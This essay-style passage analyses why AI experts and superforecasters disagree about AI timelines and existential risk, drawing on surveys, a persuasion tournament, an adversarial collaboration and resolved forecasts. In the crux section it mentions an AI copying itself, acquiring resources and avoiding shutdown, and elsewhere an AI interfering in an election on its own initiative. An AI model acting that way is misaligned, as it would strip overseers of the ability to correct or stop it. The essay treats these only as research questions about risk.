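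Comparisons over time are safer when the wording stays the same. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date moved from 2060 to 2047 for all tasks and from 2164 to 2116 for all occupations. Whatever makes people give later dates for occupations presumably affected both surveys, so it can't easily explain why both dates moved earlier. The 2023 survey included researchers from four more venues, but Grace and colleagues found this made no notable difference.

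Experts disagree widely even when they answer the same question in the same format. When researchers named the year by which they saw an even chance of machines doing every task, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years away. The top of that range is about seven times the bottom, whereas changing the format only doubled the median number of years. When other researchers gave the probability of this happening within 20 years, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 4% to 75%. The LEAP experts who disagreed widely about AI and the Millennium Prize Problems were also answering one question in one format.

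Many researchers don't seem to realise how much they disagree. AI Impacts asked 671 researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would be able to do every task, and 44% said "not much".

People who read the same question can still give different answers because they interpret its wording differently. Some of Murphy's panelists thought the description of slow progress had already come true, while Bouchard read the same page and thought it described something close to AGI. They disagree partly about what AI can do today and partly about what the description means. Questions with a measurable result, such as a score on a named test, leave much less room for differences in interpretation.

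A single format could also affect two groups differently. Superforecasters spend years learning to distinguish 1% from 0.1%, while someone without that practice may rarely write anything between 0% and 1%. If both groups think an event is very unlikely, asking for a percentage could make the less practiced group look more worried than it is. The institute could test this by giving a random half of each group the "1 in X" format. If experts' estimates of extinction fell a thousandfold while superforecasters' stayed the same, much of the gap would be due to the format. If neither group's estimates changed much, the disagreement would be real.

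## What happens when the two sides examine each other's arguments

If experts disagree because each side has missed the other's evidence, a long enough discussion should bring them closer. By Aumann's theorem, people who shared a prior would end up agreeing. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this twice by paying people with opposing views to spend weeks or months examining each other's arguments. Both projects were mainly about the danger from AI, but participants also made some forecasts of its progress.

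### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute, 169 people took part, including superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. The tournament had four stages, starting with private forecasts and then moving to team debates on an online platform. The institute rewarded accuracy and paid prizes to people whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful.

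In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, says that the median superforecaster initially gave a 0.5% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 6%. By the end, the figures had fallen to 0.38% and 3%.

The gap between the experts and the superforecasters fell by about half, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6. But the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', compared with twelve times at the start, and the superforecasters had moved away from the experts. Karger calls persuasion "largely a wash". The drop among the experts was statistically significant by the usual test, but that test assumes independent forecasts, and people who have argued with each other for months don't give independent forecasts. The experts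 may also have been reacting to the news.

Karger read many of the debates as they happened. In some, an expert would cite the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would ask why one philosopher's opinion counted as evidence. These exchanges made no progress. Others were more productive because one person pointed out a fact that the other had overlooked. So missing information caused some of the disagreement, but not much of it.

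The two groups were much closer on what AI would be able to do. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, which the institute defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. For an AI that had written three *New York Times* bestsellers, the dates were 2038 and 2050. They disagreed sharply again about the economy. The experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger's team also compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found hardly any difference in their short-term forecasts.

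Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially on distant questions, where no result would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These believers also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

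The first pattern could arise without bias, because someone who expects AI progress to compound would predict a fairly ordinary 2024 and an extraordinary 2100. The second pattern is harder to explain without bias, since it shows that people misjudged what their colleagues think, though they could still be right about AI.

The participants also may not represent their groups well. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't join because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. He suspects that some of the most worried experts stayed away too, because they would rather spend the time reducing the dangers. If people at both extremes stayed away, the tournament underestimated the disagreement.

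### Eight weeks with the other side

Some readers thought the tournament was too shallow a test. Participants had dozens of other questions to answer, and few of the experts had specialised in the case for AI risk. The institute therefore ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why and to agree on what would change their minds.

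*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project in full, and *Risk Analysis* published a version of the paper in December 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The researchers recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had given extinction from AI less than a 1% chance in the tournament. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to give it more than 10%. They chose people who could explain their views well and cooperate. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned participants.

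The sceptics read a long series of essays arguing that AI could transform the world this century, and they questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. The rest of the debate took place on a private forum.

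The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
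| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

After two months, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower probability than the least worried member of the concerned group. The ratio of the concerned group's median odds to the sceptics' fell from about 330 to about 210, so a typical sceptic would still have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 210 to reach the concerned group's median of 20%.

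Some of the small movement in forecasts had causes other than the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because politicians and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, which had come out just before the project began. Only one mentioned learning something about the arguments, which was how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one increase that only corrected a typing error. The study had no comparison group of similar people who followed the news but didn't talk to the other side, so nobody knows how the forecasts would have changed without the debate.

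### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible reasons for the disagreement. One was that participants hadn't engaged with each other's arguments, or hadn't understood them. To check, the researchers asked everyone at the end for the best three arguments on each side. They then compared the arguments people gave for their own side with the ones their opponents gave for it.

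The lists mostly matched. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for AI to kill everyone, that killing every last person is very hard, and that the case for doom is mostly theoretical. They also expected people to find ways of controlling AI. The concerned participants attributed all of these arguments to the sceptics. The concerned participants cited the speed of recent progress, the difficulty of giving AI the right goals and the pressure on companies to cut corners, and the sceptics attributed these arguments to them too. Rosenberg and colleagues count this as moderate evidence that misunderstanding wasn't the main problem.

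The other side's summary had no heading for two of the sceptics' reasons, although a few individual answers touched on them. These were that 2100 is too soon for AI to become that dangerous, and that there is little evidence that AI will want to harm large numbers of people. The summary was therefore weakest on timing and AI's likely goals, which the researchers later named among the main drivers of the disagreement.

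People can also repeat an argument without finding it compelling. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, but some on each side still thought their opponents misunderstood them or had their facts wrong. The two sides also couldn't pass on the years of experience behind their judgements in eighty hours.

### How to score a crux

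The two sides may also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, they should have been able to name events that would settle much of the argument. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view on the larger dispute.

Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes that would resolve by 2030. They turned the best 33 into questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each, and spent an hour each on a few of those. For each question, participants estimated the probability that the event would happen and the probability of an existential catastrophe if it did. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if the event didn't happen, because a consistent person's forecasts for the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, must average to that person's current forecast.

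One of their examples is a concerned participant who gives catastrophe a 25% chance and has found a crux with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the forecast falls to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the forecast rises to 29.7%. The average is

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%

If the average had come to 22%, the participant would already have had a reason to say 22%.

The same rule limits how far a sceptic can expect to move. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't think there is more than a 10% chance of it later reaching 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Sceptics who expect to change their minds very little are therefore not necessarily being stubborn.

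To compare cruxes, the researchers calculated each one's "value of information", which is how much a person expects the answer to improve their logarithmic score on the main question. The participant at 25% expects a penalty of

−0.25 ln 0.25 − 0.75 ln 0.75 ≈ 0.56

The same calculation gives a penalty of 0.23 at 6.2% and 0.61 at 29.7%. Weighted by the 20% and 80% chances, the expected penalty after learning the answer is about 0.53, which is roughly 5% lower than before. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would reduce the penalty to zero, so resolving this crux is about 5% as useful as having that certainty. At least half of the concerned participants had a crux at least this useful. At least half of the sceptics had one that would lower their expected penalty by 9.5% or more, but their starting penalty was much smaller.

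Several popular topics scored zero for the typical person in both groups, including whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 and whether the government would require companies to test AI before deploying it. Many participants thought growth had little to do with the danger, and they didn't find 4% remarkable. AI that could solve new mathematical problems would also have made little difference, so both sides could see AI improve quickly and roughly keep their forecasts. The median sceptic would have put the risk at 0.12% if such AI arrived and 0.10% if it didn't. The median concerned participant would have put it at 20% if it arrived and about 24% if it didn't.

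### The best shared crux

A crux can be informative for both sides without bringing their views closer, so the researchers also calculated how much each answer would narrow or widen the gap between every sceptic and every concerned participant, a total of 121 pairs. The most useful question was whether METR, or a group like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It was the best available crux for 49 of the pairs.

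In the pair with the middle score on this question, the researchers call the sceptic Blake and the concerned participant Yael.

| | Chance of such a finding | Catastrophe forecast now | If METR finds it | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

They start 22.7 percentage points apart. A positive finding would widen the gap to about 30 points, and without one it would narrow to about 19. The researchers averaged the pair's probabilities of a positive finding on a logarithmic scale of odds, which gives 22%. On their measure, also logarithmic, the expected gap shrinks by about 5%, or 1.2 points.

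This figure is for one pair, not for the two groups' medians, but it shows why the gap is expected to narrow. Weighted by Yael's own probabilities, Yael's two possible forecasts average 22.9%, so Yael expects the gap to stay almost the same. Blake gives METR a lower chance of finding anything, and so expects Yael's forecast to fall to about 21% on average. The question can narrow the expected gap only because they disagree about how likely each answer is.

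The two sides also wouldn't shift their views equally. Most of the expected agreement comes from cases in which nothing alarming happens by 2030 and the concerned side becomes slightly less worried. The median sceptic said a positive finding would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1%, but gave such a finding only a 1% chance. Participants also disagreed about what a finding would mean. Some on the concerned side said it would reassure them, because it would show that evaluators could catch dangerous abilities in time.

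Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that expectations about the years before 2030 don't explain most of the disagreement. This is probably right, but the 5% figure applies to one question at a time. They didn't ask what participants would think if several surprising things happened together, and the participants may have missed better questions. Ten minutes is also very little time to work out how an event should change a forecast for the end of the century.

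### Waiting for one's own side to move

For both groups, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people they already agreed with would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether, in 2030, the tournament's median superforecaster would put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 5% or higher. The typical sceptic thought there was a 5% chance of this happening, and said that if it did, they would move their own estimate of the extinction risk to 1%.

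The concerned group asked whether at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to give AI systems the intended goals, would say that their own estimate of the chance of catastrophe had halved. The typical concerned participant gave this a 20% chance and would lower their own estimate of catastrophe to 6% if it happened. The typical sceptic's estimate would not change. One sceptic explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so if their views weren't convincing now, a later change of mind might not count for much either.

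This question would therefore probably push the sides further apart. In the pair with the middle score, the concerned participant was at 30% and would go to 15% if the researchers changed their minds and about 34% if they didn't. The sceptic was at one in a billion and would stay there either way. Both thought the researchers were unlikely to change their minds, so the gap would most likely widen.

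People may follow their peers because they take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign that important new information has come out, which would be reasonable. The researchers think this is more likely than mere conformity. But if each side trusts mainly its own experts, the same announcement will shift the two groups' views by different amounts, as with the company's report of a breakthrough. Concerned participants did give some weight to superforecasters, though most sceptics gave none to alignment researchers.

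### Powerful AI by 2100, human displacement by 2450

The two groups made similar long-term forecasts about AI's abilities, though many people would expect them to disagree. Asked for the chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, the median sceptic said 90% and the median concerned participant said 88%.

They then asked in what year, if ever, AI would replace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics said never.

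The sceptics expected AI to beat people at nearly all mental work, and people to remain in charge for centuries afterwards. In follow-up calls, they argued that the last few per cent of tasks could matter a great deal and take a long time to automate, as with self-driving cars. They also expected AI to keep struggling with physical work, and thought people might choose not to use it. They gave a 20% chance that by 2100 powerful AI would exist but not be widely used, because of cost or a collective decision, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

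Forecasters who agree about 2100 can still disagree about earlier dates, since someone who expects powerful AI in 2035 and someone who expects it in 2085 could both give a 90% chance of it by 2100. But the tournament's median dates for advanced AI were only 14 years apart, while these dates for displacement are 405 years apart, so most of the disagreement is about what happens after AI becomes capable.

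However, the second question is open to interpretation. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether AI would count as the main force if people followed the advice of AI systems that served them well, or gradually merged with AI. Some participants also said they wouldn't necessarily mind AI taking over this role. Part of the 405-year gap could come from participants interpreting the question differently.

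The groups came closest to agreeing when the researchers extended the period to a thousand years and included less extreme disasters. They counted any of three outcomes caused by AI or its misuse: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

| When the first such disaster happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
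| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in this period | 60% | 70% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to 100%. Over the whole period, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one such disaster and the sceptics gave 30%. On this evidence, the sceptics were not especially optimistic about AI. They mostly expected trouble to come later, and several said that even a 1% risk of extinction was alarmingly high.

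The similar totals also cover different disasters. For the period before 2100, the concerned group's median forecasts for three kinds of AI-caused extinction add up to about 15%, out of a total of 35% for all the disasters. The sceptics' add up to 0.06%, out of 7.6%. Most of the sceptics' total was for misery or mass death that humanity survives. The disagreement is about more than whether a few people would survive, since the concerned group's median was still 32% and the sceptics' 1% for AI killing more than 60% of people within five years.

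### Worldviews

The last possible reason was that the groups held different general views of the world. Sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly. Concerned participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. These are two of the reference classes that people use for AI, and eight weeks of discussion evidently didn't persuade many participants to swap one for the other.

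The groups also disagreed about how much to trust long theoretical arguments. One sceptic asked for evidence instead of thought experiments, while several people in the concerned group thought past cases were a poor guide to something as new as AI. If a theorist published a solution to the alignment problem that most careful readers accepted, the median concerned forecast would fall from 25% to 2%, but the median sceptical forecast wouldn't change. Sceptics said they would respond to demonstrations, such as an AI that had interfered in an election on its own initiative.

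Both groups used the same form of argument to reach opposite conclusions. Sceptics said that extinction requires many things to go wrong, while the concerned group said that survival requires many things to go right. The latter was the main argument missing from the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case. If a disaster needs ten independent failures, each with a 50% chance, its probability is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If safety needs ten independent successes, each with a 90% chance, the probability of disaster is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Someone could accept every step in one of these lists and still reject the conclusion, because it depends heavily on whether safety or disaster is the outcome that requires many steps.

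An explanation this broad is hard to test. "Worldview" could cover a prior, a reference class, a theory of how AI works or an attitude to evidence, and the study didn't measure these separately. The researchers also noticed that sceptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, and some early readers guessed that the concerned group might be more open to new experiences. With 11 people on each side, these are only leads. It would help to know whether the same people divide the same way over long theoretical arguments on other subjects.

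### Common ground on the next few years

At a CSET workshop in July 2025, people from the camps behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who took part, then brought together a larger group from the two teams to write the joint statement that Asterisk published that November.

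Both teams thought AI could match or beat human experts on all the main existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They agreed that strong AGI, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, would probably not arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* team's median dates for it ran from 2030 to 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

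The two sides' forecasts differ greatly for 2040 but are similar for 2028. The teams agree that AI will speed up research only moderately while people still have to do part of the work, so their dispute over self-improvement is mostly about later years. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if anyone builds and deploys strong AGI within the decade, their account will have failed or stopped being useful.

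Some of the agreement is weaker than it looks. Several of the shared forecasts are only that something is "possible", which is as vague as the "serious possibility" in the 1951 intelligence report. The two sides also set out to list what they had in common. Even so, their failed search for disagreements at the workshop is informative, because there they were trying to disagree. The result also fits the tournament, where the most and least worried participants gave similar short-term forecasts.

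Near-term agreement makes the dispute harder to settle. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the tournament's two groups have been about equally accurate so far, and a result that both sides predicted can't show which of them understands the long run better. The *AI 2027* and *Normal Technology* teams said they were working on measurements that could distinguish between their predicted futures in advance.

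They had more success with policy. Both teams want outside audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also agree that current AI should not control critical systems on its own, and that a rapid, secret jump in AI ability would be dangerous. Karger had wondered after the tournament whether people whose risk estimates differ tenfold might still support the same measures. One sceptic in the 2023 study saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies. That reasoning holds better for measures with few drawbacks than for those with serious ones, such as a long halt to AI development.

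### Adversarial collaborations in other sciences

People in other fields rarely give up their positions either. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, heard from 29 scholars who had worked on 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and economics. About 34% said they or their opponents had updated their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated. One scholar said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider".

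No participant reported that the results had favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent hadn't changed position enough. Some of these reports may be accurate, since many of the projects found that each theory held under different conditions. But it can't be true in general that neither side did better, so Isch and colleagues suspect that motivated reasoning persists even in these projects.

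The 34% figure probably makes the method look more effective than it is. The researchers contacted 87 people but heard only from those whose projects had led to a publication or were close to one. They also relied on people's memories of how their views had changed. The institute's study recorded forecasts before and after, and 15 of its 22 participants revised their view of AI catastrophe, not counting the typing error. This share is much higher than 34%, but the two sides hardly converged because most of the changes were small and the sceptics' went in both directions.

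The scholars in the survey had an advantage over the AI forecasters because they could design an experiment, run it and look at the results together within a few years. The forecasters, who debated AI in 2023, could agree on questions, but most of the answers won't be known until 2030, and the answer to the main question won't be known until 2100.

The two sides can also agree on a test that doesn't address their main disagreement. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports an experiment from an adversarial collaboration on consciousness, explains that every theory being compared must make a prediction about the test. Researchers may therefore have to settle for a test that is peripheral to those theories. The question about METR has a similar weakness. One sceptic pointed out that an AI might only just manage to copy itself and avoid shutdown, might have no tendency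 to hurt anyone, and might prompt people to improve their safeguards. The two sides could therefore still disagree about whether the AI was dangerous, even if METR reported exactly what they had agreed to look for.

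## Whether resolved forecasts favour one side

Some of the events that forecasters disagreed about have now happened or missed their deadlines. Forecasters who expected more from AI have usually scored better on questions about tests and mathematics. But they have no clear lead across all resolved questions, and forecasters with very different long-run views have been about equally accurate.

### The first 38 results from the 2022 tournament

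The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 172 questions, and 38 had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute released the scores that September and summarised them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of the questions were about AI's results on tests. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
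|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters were further off. For each of the four results, the experts' probability was between 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, these ratios could be multiplied, and the experts would have given the whole set about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. But the same improvements in language models raised all four scores, so the results are far from independent. Treating them as a single typical result gives a ratio of about 3. The evidence favours the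 experts by a ratio somewhere between 3 and 65, probably nearer 3.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between an average participant and one at the 57th percentile. The difference was not statistically significant.

The experts' lead on AI largely disappears when all the questions are counted, because many of the others were about energy, carbon capture and weapons. Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the median superforecaster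 had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. People who expected fast technological progress therefore forecast better on the AI questions and worse on the climate ones.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, which were to assume that nothing would change and to extend the current trend. Both did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Their results are a good reason to check a forecast against the trend, but a method that does well on such questions can still miss a sudden change.

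The participants were more accurate than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but even the median didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

The institute sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks humanity faces by 2100. It found no consistent pattern, and all the correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were close to zero. This is consistent with the experts' better record on AI because the accuracy scores covered every topic, not just AI. The participants most and least worried about AI had also made similar short-term forecasts, so their scores could hardly have distinguished the two groups.

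### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, an online publication about AI, surveyed 421 people on where they expected AI to be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI describes the respondents as fairly junior, with most of those who had worked in AI reporting five years of experience or less. Half expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030.

| | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
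|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

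The median forecasts for the tests were mostly close to the results, with some too high and others too low. But a single new model could change people's forecasts substantially. OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% while the survey was open. The median of the forecasts made before its release was well below the final result, and the median of those made afterwards was somewhat above it.

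Forecasters underestimated three companies' combined revenue by almost half, partly because their starting figure was too low. It used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the three companies' combined total had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. But many respondents also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion from the corrected starting figure, but it grew about 4.8-fold.

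People who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher forecasts for the tests than people who expected them later. The group with longer timelines scored 0.07 points better on accuracy, a small gap given that individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance 39% of the time.

This is a weak test of the wider dispute, because 90% of respondents expected such machines by 2040 and hardly anyone thought they were many decades away. The survey mostly compared people who expected them in the 2020s with people who expected them in the 2030s.

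Some people with very short timelines did well. Cotra came third. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Kokotajlo, all on the project's staff, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They gained by expecting more progress on Cybench and less public concern than others did. They did worst on software and machine-learning tests, where they expected too much progress. The staff rankings cover only those who agreed to share their names, and their colleague Lifland, who decided how the questions resolved, kept his score anonymous.

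Respondents could also add ranges that they were 80% sure contained the answer. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it on the five tests, but only 58% did on revenue. These rates are much better than those in most of the psychology experiments on overprecision. Still, each percentage depends on a single outcome, so one surprise can make nearly everyone's range miss.

The AI Digest ran a new survey in January 2026, but its questions cover the whole year and haven't resolved yet. A separate forecast for 2026 soon proved too low. In late 2025, LEAP asked what the top score would be on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey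 closed.

The apparent five years of progress in a few weeks comes from a section of the test with only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. A reader pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one, and that together they had solved three different problems.

People who expect fast progress have also made predictions that clearly failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five well-known predictions with settled outcomes, and only the one about an Olympiad gold medal came true. The site counts the other four as failures: that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, become smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents that year. Because the site picks the most prominent predictions, the list is weak evidence of how accurate such people usually are.

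### The Millennium Prize Problems

The most dramatic results came in 2026. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports what 277 experts estimated in August and September 2025 as the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one.

| Deadline | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Top tenth began at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% | 44.5% |
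| End of 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 65.4% |
| End of 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% | 95% |

The medians for 2027 and 2030 are almost exactly what a simple base rate would give. People had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the Clay Mathematics Institute announced the prizes, which is about 4% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one more solution within *t* years is

1 − 0.96^*t*

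A rate of one problem solved in 25 years implies a probability of about 9% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 47% by 2040. The experts may not have done this calculation, but many of those with low forecasts mentioned the base rate. Those with high forecasts mostly ignored it or said that AI would change it.

In September 2026, less than a year after the LEAP survey closed, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The agents found that part of a fluid can, in theory, start to flow infinitely fast. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison, the company tried its system on all the open Millennium problems, and the agents reached this result after about 88 hours.

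On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the next day independent mathematicians verified every step with several checking programs.

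Some experts were right for partly mistaken reasons. Many with high forecasts relied on a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" a problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes. They were right about the problem but not the company. On the other side, one expert cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems.

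The timing seems to have surprised people more than AI's involvement did. At the end of 2024, 225 forecasters gave a 40% chance on Metaculus' *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* That question didn't have LEAP's early deadlines, so a forecaster could have thought that AI was quite likely to solve the next problem but that nobody would solve one for years.

### How the question resolves

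The mathematics question resolves before the survey question. For a "Yes", Murphy and colleagues require credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that a solution was found by AI, or by people who testify that AI helped them substantially. A majority of five specialists must then agree that the part done with AI was original and important, and probably could not have been done without it. If there are no credible reports by the deadline, the answer is "No".

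The prize itself will take longer, because a solution must first appear in a refereed journal or similar outlet, then survive at least two years of scrutiny and win broad acceptance (Naru News, *What are the Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). Several LEAP experts gave low forecasts for this reason, but LEAP's question requires only a reported solution, so they were answering a harder question than the one asked.

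The Clay Mathematics Institute's wording mostly points to "Yes". In September, its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said the problem "has apparently been settled". On 4 December, its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement of a formally verified Riemann proof "a moment of enormous historic significance" and said mathematicians still face an arduous journey to understand the proof. A strict reader might say Clay has reported two announcements but not yet confirmed a solution. Clay has until the end of 2027 to be more explicit, so "Yes" looks likely by that deadline and more likely by 2030.

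The five specialists would also have to separate the AI's contribution from the people's. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's team, and a second team working on related problems, relied heavily on a strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper describes the result as joint work by mathematicians and AI models. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. These accounts clearly fit "substantially assist", but they make it harder to judge whether the AI worked "independently".

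In late 2025, the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams both expected that AI would not independently discover new science by early 2029. If a discovery counts as independent when AI agents do nearly all the work on a problem that people chose, this expectation proved wrong more than two years before that date. It could still hold if AI must also pick the problem and invent the strategy, or if "science" means work that needs experiments. Either way, the result favours neither team, because both made the same forecast.

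Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is stricter, requiring AI to work on its own and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In early 2025, the median forecast among its 14 forecasters was December 2033. That question could stay open for years after LEAP's resolves.

Small differences in wording have affected other LEAP questions too. In mid-2026 the median expert gave a 50% chance that the American, British or EU authorities would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the suspension, because Anthropic had already released the models.

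### Time horizons

LEAP's experts also underestimated how quickly AI would manage longer software tasks. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to forecast the longest time horizon METR would have measured by the end of the year, at an 80% success rate. The longest measured when the survey began was 1.5 hours.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
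| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year with an even chance of an 8-hour horizon | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already close to the forecasts for December, with more than seven months left.

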